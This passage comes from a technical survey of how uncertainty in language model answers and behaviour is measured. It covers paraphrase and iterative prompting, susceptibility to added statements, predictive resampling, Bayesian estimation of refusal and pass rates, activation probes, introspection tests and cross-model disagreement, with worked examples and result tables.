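Nemani and colleagues' student produces a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to each possible set of answer probabilities. This lets it separate disagreement between prompts from randomness within them, which it couldn't do if it learned only the ensemble's average prediction. For two answers, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (2, 2) and (20, 20) both average 50–50, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The second is much more concentrated around 50–50, so its epistemic part is 0.018 bits, compared with 0.158 for the first.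 Nemani and colleagues report that such students can perform about as well as the ensemble, but they tested only classification, and training the student still requires the ensemble's many runs.

The choice of paraphrases can matter more than the formula. In the example at the start of this section, the paraphrase uncertainty is 0.007 bits with only the first two wordings and 0.526 bits with the third added. Language models tend to write tidy paraphrases, but real prompts also vary in language, formatting and spelling mistakes, as Herbold and Lemmerich point out. A model could give stable answers to five polished wordings of a question and still fail when a user types "capital scotland".

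Making the prompts more varied creates the opposite risk that some may no longer mean the same thing. In the Lloyd Webber example, one of GPT-5-nano's paraphrases replaced "musical" with "creation", which is broader. Song and colleagues' method, GAAP, changes prompts more aggressively by replacing keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deleting words and recombining parts of sentences. Inv-Entropy had a higher AUROC with GAAP than with ordinary paraphrases on all three datasets compared, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. But a narrower term can change the correct answer, so some of the variation in answers under GAAP may come from the model correctly answering a different question.

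## What do a model's reactions to added text show about what it knows?

A model that splits its answers evenly between two names may be guessing, or both names may be right. For example, a model asked to name a city in the United Kingdom can answer "London" in one run and "Leeds" in the next even when it knows that both are correct. A clear question can have one right answer or several, so clarifying or paraphrasing it may not reveal which it has.

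Several methods try to tell whether a model knows an answer or is guessing by adding a statement to the prompt, usually a possible answer, and measuring how much the model's answers change. They should change little if the model has learned the answer, but should tend to follow the suggestion if it is guessing.

### Showing a model its own answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a method called iterative prompting. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes how it works. A program asks the model a question, adds its answer to the prompt and asks again. The program then groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the mutual information between successive answers. Strong dependence between answers suggests that the model doesn't know the truth.

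Suppose a model first gives answers A and B equal probability, but when the prompt includes one of them, it repeats that answer with probability 0.9. The mutual information between the first and second answers is again 0.531 bits, by the same arithmetic as for the two disagreeing parameter settings, with the first answer in place of the setting. If the model instead stays at 50–50 whichever answer it sees, as it should when both are right, the mutual information is 0. The entropy of the first answer is 1 bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

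The method assumes that correct answers to the same question are independent of one another. Leeds is just as good an example of a British city after someone has said "London". Let P be the true distribution of answers, and let Q(y₁, y₂) be the probability that the model answers y₁ and then, after seeing y₁, answers y₂. Under the assumption, the true probability of the pair is P(y₁)P(y₂), and the divergence between the model and the truth splits exactly:

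KL(Q ‖ P × P) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + KL(Q₁ ‖ P) + KL(Q₂ ‖ P)

Q₁ is the model's distribution for the first answer, and Q₂ is its distribution for the second, averaged over the first. Neither divergence on the right can be negative, so the total, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is at least as large as the mutual information. You can calculate this lower bound without knowing P. It also holds for longer chains of answers if you replace the mutual information with the sum of the entropies of the individual answers minus the entropy of the whole chain.

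A lower limit can show that a model is ignorant, but not that it knows the answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains has a mutual information of 0, so the method misses confident errors. The limit can also be far below the actual divergence. If a question has one right answer and the model gives any probability to a wrong one, the divergence is infinite, because the true probability of the wrong answer is 0. The mutual information may still rank questions usefully, but its size is a poor measure of how wrong the model is.

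The assumption can fail because of how the model treats the repeated question. Someone who has just heard "London" and is asked again for a British city might reasonably assume that the questioner wants a different one. If a model knows two right answers and always switches to the other, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A model that copies whatever is in its prompt gets the same score. In both cases the model's answers are dependent because of how it handles the prompt, not because of a gap in its knowledge.

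Sharma and David adapted iterative prompting and semantic entropy to computer programs. They treat two programs as the same if both behave identically on every input. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so their method runs each program on symbols instead of numbers and compares the results up to a fixed depth. It groups together three correct programs that count passengers over 60, although their code differs, and separates three wrong ones that read the age from different places in the record.

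On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, more uncertain answers tended to be less correct. Sharma and David call this correlation strong in their abstract but weak in their list of contributions. They also report that withholding programs when uncertainty was high reduced the false positive rate to 0.02%, though a system could achieve that by withholding nearly every program. Iterative prompting should also help less with programming than with questions that have several right answers. A well-specified programming task has only one correct behaviour, so answers rarely vary because several are right, and mutual information has little advantage over entropy.

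### Statements about familiar and invented entities

The added text can also come from someone other than the model. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, put statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured their effect on the answer. Their persuasion score for a statement c is the divergence

KL(P(Y | x, c) ‖ P(Y | x))

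where x is a question about a particular entity, such as a person or a country. Averaging this score over all the statements gives the entity's susceptibility score, which is the mutual information between the answer and the statement. It is 0 if every statement leaves the same answer distribution, and it equals the full entropy of the answer if the statement always determines the answer.

Du and colleagues covered 122 types of fact, such as a country's capital or official language. For each type, they took 50 real entities from a public database, had GPT-4 invent 50 more, and wrote 600 statements, split equally among plain, emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of…") and negative. They tested six versions of Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

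If susceptibility reflects weak knowledge, it should be higher for the invented entities, which the model can't know anything about. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, it was significantly higher for 73 of the 122 types of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The gap generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities.

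Du and colleagues also counted how often each entity appeared near the correct answer in Pythia's training text. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was only −0.23, but the highest susceptibility scores fell more clearly as the count rose. A very high score therefore suggested that the fact was rare in the training text, though facts with low scores could be rare too.

These scores describe only the next token after the question, because sampling full answers would have required too much computation. Two answers that begin with the same token therefore count as one. The scores also depend on which statements the experimenter chose. If every statement named the same wrong capital, susceptibility would be 0 even if the model always answered with that capital, because its answer would not depend on which statement the prompt contained.

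### Weak knowledge or proper deference to evidence?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues interpret maximal susceptibility as a sign of "shaky knowledge" in the weights. But a well-informed model should also change its answer when given good evidence, such as a recent news report that a country has a new president. The size of the change depends on both the strength of the stored belief and the weight the model gives to the added text.

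Bayes' rule separates the two. Suppose a source names the right one of two answers nine times out of ten. Any listener should then multiply the odds of the answer it names by 9. After a false statement, a model that starts at odds of 9 to 1 for the right answer should move to 1 to 1, and a model that starts at 1 to 1 should move to 1 to 9. The table adds a third model, which has the knowledge but treats the source as far more reliable than it is and multiplies the odds by 81. The susceptibility scores assume that true and false statements are equally common.

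| Model | Chance of the right answer alone | After a true statement | After a false statement | Susceptibility (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge, weighs the source correctly | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.273 |
| Lacks the knowledge, weighs the source correctly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| Has the knowledge, trusts the source too much | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.751 |

The third model has the highest susceptibility, although it has as much knowledge as the first. After a false statement, its answers look the same as those of the model with no knowledge. An experimenter can tell these two models apart by checking their answers when no statement is added, but only if the experimenter knows which answer is right.

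Du and colleagues compared real entities with invented ones, which keeps the statements similar while changing what the model could have learned. This comparison is good evidence that stored knowledge reduces susceptibility on average. It can't show whether a large shift for one particular entity is a fault, because following the statement is reasonable when the model has no other information.

Another approach is to keep the entity the same and change the quality of the statement. On open questions, Du and colleagues found that statements mentioning the entity were significantly more persuasive than statements about something else for 95% to 100% of the types of fact, depending on the model, as proper deference would require. On yes-or-no questions, however, emphatic statements tended to be more persuasive than plain ones, although "definitely" adds little evidence. Du and colleagues suspect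 that the models associate "definitely" with "yes" and "not" with "no".

Iterative prompting avoids part of this difficulty. A model's own guess contains no new evidence, so a model that identified the added text as its own should not change its answer. But if the prompt presents the guess as someone else's claim, the third model in the table would follow it too.

### Using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth

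To test whether a model's reactions reveal what it doesn't know, we need an independent way to tell what was knowable. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this by comparing a small model's predictions of single tokens in ordinary text with a larger model's. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. When the small model is unsure of the next token, they label its uncertainty epistemic if the large model is nearly certain, and aleatoric if the large model is also unsure.

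Their repeated-prompt test, which they call the In-Context Learning Test, uses only the small model:

1. The small model lists its most likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate, a program builds a new prompt from the original text, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again.
3. The small model predicts the next token after each new prompt, and the program calculates the entropy of each prediction.
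4. The lowest of these entropies is the score.

A low score means that at least one suggestion made the model nearly certain, which should indicate missing knowledge.

To check that a model could learn to react this way, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small one on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or chosen at random each time. After training, the model copied a suggested answer only when the question had a fixed answer, and it did so even when the suggestion was wrong. Real text has no such label, so a model would have to infer whether a suggestion is relevant.

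On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the repeated-prompt test had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B as the small model and the 30B or 65B model providing the labels. The small model's original entropy scored 0.52 to 0.56, partly because Ahdritz and colleagues had selected tokens with similar entropies. The test scored only 0.61 with LLaMA 30B as the small model, and on Pythia it scored 0.53 to 0.54, about the same as guessing.

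In one comparison with LLaMA 7B, removing the separating marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that the marker makes the suggestion look like information from another document. The model's reaction therefore depends on the format as well as its knowledge, and a developer would have to find a format that works for each model family.

Probes, which don't add any text, did much better. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model (its activations). Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA 7B's activations to predict whether the large model would be certain. The table gives AUROCs for tokens on which the small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits.

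| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (as in training) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Probes trained only on Wikipedia worked fairly well on other kinds of text, which suggests that they detect something more general than Wikipedia's vocabulary. But the test was easier than real use, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain. When they included these tokens for the pair of 7B and 65B models, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

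The labels also have a systematic error. If neither model has learned the date of an obscure battle, both are unsure and their uncertainty is labeled aleatoric, even though a history book would give the date. A probe trained on these labels learns which gaps a larger model would fill. That could help a system decide when to consult the larger model, but the probe would miss gaps that both models share. The method also works on tokens rather than meanings.

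### From one earlier answer to a long run

A single earlier answer can reveal only part of a coherent model's uncertainty. In the example with two credible parameter settings, the epistemic uncertainty was 0.531 bits, and seeing one answer from the true setting removed only 0.320 of them. More answers would reveal more of the uncertainty, until it was clear which setting had produced them.

Predictive resampling extends this idea to a model with no adjustable parameters. The program samples an answer from the model, adds it to the prompt as if it were an observation, and repeats. The model's probabilities should eventually settle in each run, but a new run may settle on different probabilities because the sampled answers differ. The distribution of these final probabilities across runs is the martingale posterior, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2023. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024)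 explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that the spread of this distribution represents epistemic uncertainty and that, in practice, each run stops after many steps.

For example, an urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. After each draw, you return the ball and add another with the same letter. The first draw is 50–50, but if it gives A, the chance of A on the next draw is 2/3. Over a long run, the share of A settles at some value between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The table compares the urn with two other processes that also start at 50–50.

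| Process | Final probability of A | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all earlier answers | 0.5 in every run | 1 | 0 |
| Urn | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Repeats its first answer forever | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation is the usual one, except that it uses the final probabilities from each run instead of the predictions from each parameter setting. It doesn't require training an ensemble or specifying a prior over weights.

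All this depends on the martingale property. If θₙ is the model's answer distribution after n earlier answers, the property requires that

E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

for every n and k. Individual runs may move up or down, but the average future prediction must equal the current one. The urn satisfies this, because after the first draw the chance of A is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1/3, which averages 1/2. If a model starts at 50% for A but its average after five of its own answers is 70%, then its first prediction contradicts its later ones. It's then unclear which of them represents its belief, and the spread of the final probabilities no longer measures uncertainty about a stable quantity.

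### Are language models coherent enough?

Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general, because the models they tested violated the martingale property on artificial tasks with known statistical solutions, such as generating random numbers.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they could read the exact probability of each option. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous output. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues compare this to a warm-up period, after which the model's predictions might be coherent.

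A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's probability of answering A starts at 50%, moves to 90% if it answers A or 10% if it answers B, then returns to 50% after the next answer. The average over runs is always 50%, but anyone who has seen the latest answer can predict which way the probability will move next.

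Two methods reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most. Seeding collects several independent answers to the question in the normal way and puts them in the prompt before the long run starts. The other method fine-tunes the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The last three columns give the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

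| Method | Accuracy: TinyMMLU | ARC | Commonsense | Calibration error: TinyMMLU | ARC | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Long run | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Long run, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

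Without seeds, the long run lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 50%. Kim and colleagues describe the stable distribution as the model's true belief, but it's hard to see why it should replace a more accurate one. The instructions may have contributed to the drop, since they included a sample output with a mixture of letters, though Kim and colleagues say that the models used this sample only for the layout.

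They also argue that seeding leaves the average belief unchanged, but the accuracies differ, and identical averages would have given identical answers. The seeds come from the model's response to the bare question, while the long run starts from a prompt with extra instructions, and these two prompts evidently produce different distributions.

Greater coherence didn't reliably improve calibration either. Compared with a direct answer, adding five seeds roughly halved the calibration error on TinyMMLU but nearly doubled it on CommonsenseQA. The fine-tuned model with five seeds beat a direct answer on all three sets and improved most, in relative terms, on CommonsenseQA, the source of its training questions. Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true, so a model could become perfectly coherent and still repeat the same mistakes.

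Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the company Hassana Labs, argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that exact coherence is too strict a standard. The order of past coin tosses doesn't matter for estimating how often the coin lands heads, but a language model's prediction usually changes when someone reorders them. To find out how much this worsens its predictions, Chlon and colleagues measure their extra surprise, in bits, compared with those of an ideal Bayesian.

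After 256 symbols from a random source, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. Both figures were roughly half as large for a 14-billion-parameter version. These amounts are small, since a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. But after that many symbols, predicting the observed frequencies works almost as well as the ideal method, so the comparison is more informative after only four symbols. At that point, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over different orders, were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, with an excess of 0.011 bits for two possible symbols and 0.116 bits for four.

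Using a single arbitrary order also worsened predictions more for some models than for others. Chlon and colleagues tested questions that came with evidence passages in no meaningful order. Averaging the predictions over several orders reduced surprisal by 0.150 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.014 bits for Llama 3.1 8B.

These results support using language models as approximately Bayesian predictors when the prompt contains the relevant data, but they don't establish that a martingale posterior is accurate for a factual question. In the tests with random symbols, Chlon and colleagues could calculate the ideal prediction and give the model observations from a known source. A factual question has no such reference, and predictive resampling gives the model its own answers instead. An error in one prediction therefore becomes part of the text used for the next, and the final spread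 can reflect how the model tends to continue lists as well as its uncertainty about the answer.

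## How is uncertainty about a model's behaviour measured?

Developers often want to know how a model will behave on an input, for example whether it will refuse a harmful request, finish a task or decline to answer. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in half of all runs. Someone who knows this rate exactly still can't tell whether the model will refuse on the next run, and more testing won't help. A tester who doesn't know the rate is also uncertain about the rate itself, and more testing does reduce that uncertainty.

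The entropy decomposition separates uncertainty about the refusal rate from the randomness of each run, with the unknown rate in place of the parameter setting. If the tester considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the split is the same as for the urn described earlier, and 0.279 of the 1 bit comes from not knowing the rate. After 500 refusals in 1,000 runs, the total is still 1 bit, but less than 0.001 bits comes from not knowing the rate.

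### Estimating a rate from repeated runs

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each prompt produces the tested behaviour at its own unknown rate, and describes the tester's belief about that rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) covers rates between 0 and 1 and has a mean of a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) makes every rate equally likely. If the behaviour occurs r times in n runs, the belief changes from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The table starts from Beta(1, 1), and the behaviour it counts is failure.

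| Runs | Failures | Belief about the failure rate | Mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 21% |
| 200 | 0 | Beta(1, 201) | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In the second row, the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)²¹, which falls to 5% at x = 0.133. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a model that fails about one time in eight. The prior also matters with so few runs. A Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, would give a mean failure rate of 2.4% instead of 4.5%.

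Kher and colleagues combine results across a benchmark's prompts by drawing a rate for each prompt from its distribution, then calculating whatever summary the tester wants, such as the average rate, the worst rate or the number of prompts above a threshold. This treats the prompts as independent, which can give odd results. Suppose a model passes all 20 runs on each of 100 prompts. With uniform priors, the tester should expect 11 of the prompts to have failure rates above 10%, and the median estimate of the worst prompt's failure rate is 21%. Most people would conclude from 2,000 runs without a failure that failures are rare across the whole set. Kher and colleagues list independence among their limitations and suggest a hierarchical model, in which the results for one prompt inform the estimates for the others.

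### Choosing which prompt to run next

Repeated runs are expensive for agents that take many steps per task. Kher and colleagues therefore choose each run by how much they expect it to reduce uncertainty about the number of prompts with a pass rate above a threshold.

If the threshold is 50%, a prompt that nobody has run yet has a 50% chance of exceeding it, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the count. One run moves that chance to 75% or 25%, and either way the contribution falls to 0.1875. A prompt that has passed ten runs out of ten has a 99.95% chance of exceeding the threshold, and another run would reduce its contribution by less than a millionth on average. The program therefore runs the new prompt.

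The expected reduction depends on the unknown pass rate. The greedy version of the method uses the mean of the rate's current distribution. The Thompson sampling version draws a rate at random from that distribution, so it explores more. Kher and colleagues compared both with a round-robin that runs every prompt equally often.

| Benchmark | System | What counts as a pass | Runs saved by the greedy version |
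|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 80 prompts | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini gives the preferred reply | More than 50% |
| JailbreakBench, 100 harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | The model refuses | No clear saving |
| ALFWorld, 15 simulated household tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | The agent completes the task | About 43% |
| GAIA, 27 research questions | GPT-5.4 nano with web search | The agent answers correctly | About 43% |

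The saving disappeared on JailbreakBench because the model refused most requests nearly every time, and confirming that a rate is above the 95% threshold takes many runs. The program therefore had to keep testing almost every prompt. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy version saved 54% to 84% on this benchmark too. All these savings are relative to the estimate from the complete set of recorded runs, which may differ from the true rates.

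Repeated runs also changed what the benchmarks showed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano looked equally good on average, but GPT-4o mini won more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano did so on about 20 others. Neither won reliably on the rest. On ALFWorld, the agent failed four tasks in a single run that always picked the most likely token, but it completed two of them in at least 10 of 15 runs that sampled tokens at random. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one harmful request less than 2% of the time. The independence assumption can't explain this finding, because the estimate could be that low only if the model almost never refused at least one of the requests in the data.

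Kher and colleagues also argue that a single run overstates reliability, since one run on GAIA passed 17 of the 27 questions while only about 6 had a pass rate above 90%. But the count from one run estimates the average pass rate, not how many questions the model passes consistently. The average pass rate was 54%, or 14.6 questions per run, with a standard deviation of up to 2.6 questions, so the 17 could be above average by chance.

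These estimates apply only to prompts someone has tested. A user's question is usually new, and running it 20 times before answering would be impractical.

### Forecasting behaviour before the first token

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained on a model's activations. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts how the model will behave over the whole output. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is true to create the training labels, because a program can check from the output whether the model abstained or broke the required format.

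The probe predicts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the model runs as usual. Ashok and May use held-out examples to set the threshold at the lowest confidence above which the probe's predictions are right at least 90% of the time. They base this on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to bound a classifier's error rate, provided new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

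However, the standard conformal guarantee applies to all inputs together, and not necessarily to accuracy on the inputs the probe selects. A threshold that only just reaches 90% accuracy on the held-out examples also tends to fall short on new ones. For instance, if the probe was right on 27 of 30 held-out predictions, a uniform prior gives an expected accuracy of 87.5%. In one of Ashok and May's tests, accuracy on new examples fell to 84%.

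For abstention, they prompted the model to reason aloud and then answer, or decline if the question seemed unanswerable. The probe made a prediction for about 15% of the questions in the KnownUnknown dataset and 44% in SelfAware, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. It made predictions for 83% of WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful and harmless requests, but that figure concerns safety refusals, which have little to do with what the model knows. The accuracies are also hard to judge without knowing how often the model abstained. If it declined 90% of the questions, a program that always predicted abstention would be right 90% of the time.

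The other behaviours gave mixed results:

- In multiple-choice tests where the model explained its reasoning first, the probe predicted the final answer for 37% of questions on average.
- When the output had to follow a fixed JSON format, the probe predicted failures for a little over 8% of prompts on two datasets and made no predictions on a third.
- It could predict whether the model would express low confidence for only about 4% of questions.

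Some of these limits come from the randomness discussed at the start of the section. If a model abstains on a question in 60% of runs, no forecast of a single run can be right more than 60% of the time. Probes were more accurate on larger models and often needed fewer than 1,000 training examples.

An operator can use the predicted answer instead of generating the reasoning. On 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. When the probes were trained on other datasets for the same task, computation fell by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. This test covered fewer tasks, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that probes can be too confident on unfamiliar data. The test didn't include abstention. The published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*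 adds that a warning system built on such probes reduced successful attempts to bypass a model's safety training by 91%.

Huang et al. (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, identified internal variables that play a causal role in how a model produces its answer, then used them to predict the model's behaviour. On unfamiliar inputs, these predictions were better than those based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

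Other probes monitor the text as the model writes it, so a correct alarm may come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied outputs that degenerate into loops. Probes on a Mistral model detected 99% of these failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started. On Llama and Apertus models, the alarm came before the loop started in more than half of the failures. In a further test, this happened in only 20% of failures for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

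### Can a model predict its own answers?

A probe requires access to the model's activations. Asking the model what it would do is simpler, but is useful only if its answer is more reliable than an outsider's guess.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, and the models in general did about as well as always guessing the most common response. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time on new datasets, though the kinds of question were the same as in training.

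That improvement could come from learning general patterns in the examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, was 17 percentage points less accurate at predicting Llama 70B than Llama 70B was at predicting itself. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. But the models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories, and even the third word of a response.

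The most natural explanation is self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer internally and then reports a property of it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would use information an outsider can't get from the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such results don't show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. For someone who only wants an accurate forecast, that distinction matters less than whether the model's advantage extends to other properties.

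Models often show no special knowledge of themselves when asked about their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, and compared their reports with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models had no advantage in judging themselves. They tended to report a low temperature when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, an inference any reader of the prompt could make. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with grammar, where a model's stated judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

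*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, uses a game to test the more useful ability to predict whether an answer will be right. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. The score was the correlation between the choice to answer and whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. Most models scored above chance, but the highest score was 0.32. For a model that knew half the answers and passed on half the questions, a score of 0.32 would mean making the right choice 66% of the time. Some of this success may come from surface cues such as the length of the question.

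The same report describes a second game that requires a model to anticipate its own answer. The experimenters showed the model a multiple-choice question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong without revealing that answer, and asked for a different one. Several models changed their answers more often than when the experimenters said only that the response had been lost. But a model could also do this by choosing more randomly, as did two of the four models whose probabilities were available.

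### Can a model summarise its answer distribution?

A good self-report would list the answers a model might give and how likely each one is. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) measures how well a written summary does this. It collects 50 answers to a question from one model, then draws a new answer from that model and hides one word of it. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them over many hidden words, so lower is better.

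For example, a summary might give Edmund Barton a 70% chance of having been Australia's first prime minister and mention two other candidates. Given this summary, the second model should fill the gap in "Edmund _ was elected in 1901" with about the same probabilities as when it is given the 50 answers. In a test with human raters, the score agreed with the majority's choice between two summaries nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another.

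The table gives scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three sets of factual questions. The scores in the first column use the model's single most likely answer as the summary.

| Model | Single answer | Model asked for a summary | Summary after written reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
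| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

For these four models, asking for a summary was no better than giving one answer. Across all 20 models tested, Kirchhof and colleagues found that neither prompting nor reasoning reliably helped, and fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. The summaries had the right format, but the alternatives they listed often weren't answers the model would give. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities for 36% of the questions even though its sampled answers all agreed.

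A single answer is hard to improve on partly because it's a perfect summary when the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did for half the questions. The size of the differences is also hard to interpret because the score has no natural scale. But nearly every model scored better when given its own sampled answers, so summarising wasn't the obstacle. On a subset of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, compared with 90 for summaries written by people. Sampling and summarising ten answers took a little over twice as long as giving a single answer.

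### Predictable answers can be wrong

A forecast of a model's behaviour is most useful when the behaviour determines what to do next. If a probe predicts that the model will abstain, the system can search for a document immediately instead of waiting for it to reason and then decline. If a summary gives two candidate answers, the user can see what to check.

Measuring uncertainty about a model's behaviour does not establish whether its answers are true. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run. A tester can precisely estimate how often it makes this error, a probe can predict the error, and the summary "Sydney" describes the answer distribution perfectly. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, the probes' accuracy was close to that of guessing. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can find only information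 that the activations already encode, and that whether an answer is wrong may depend on facts the model lacks.

Unpredictability is more informative, because the model was more likely to be mistaken on questions where the probe failed to predict its choice. A system could therefore compare the forecast with the finished answer and treat a mismatch as a warning. This would still miss the Sydney error, and it would require generating the answer, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

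Having a model summarise its own sampled answers helps in a similar way, by adding possibilities that a single answer leaves out. A language model acting as judge found the correct answer in 76.0% of these summaries, compared with 71.3% of single answers.

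## Do these measures pick out wrong answers?

No score based on how much a single model's answers vary can detect a confident error, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model, and another model is a readily available source.

### Comparing answers across models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare one model's answers with those of models from other developers. They need only the text of the answers, so the method also works when token probabilities are private. Let s be the similarity of two answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same meaning. Draw two answers, r and r′, from the model being tested and one answer, q, from another model. Averaged over many draws and over all the other models,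 the three scores are

aleatoric = 1 − E[s(r, r′)]

total = 1 − E[s(r, q)]

epistemic = total − aleatoric = E[s(r, r′)] − E[s(r, q)]

The epistemic part is therefore high when a model's answers agree more with each other than with the other models' answers. The table gives examples in which the other models all behave alike.

| Model being tested | Other models | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
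| Always Canberra | Always Canberra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Canberra | Always Sydney | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Canberra, half Sydney | Half Canberra, half Sydney | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% Canberra, 40% Sydney | Always Canberra | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.4 |

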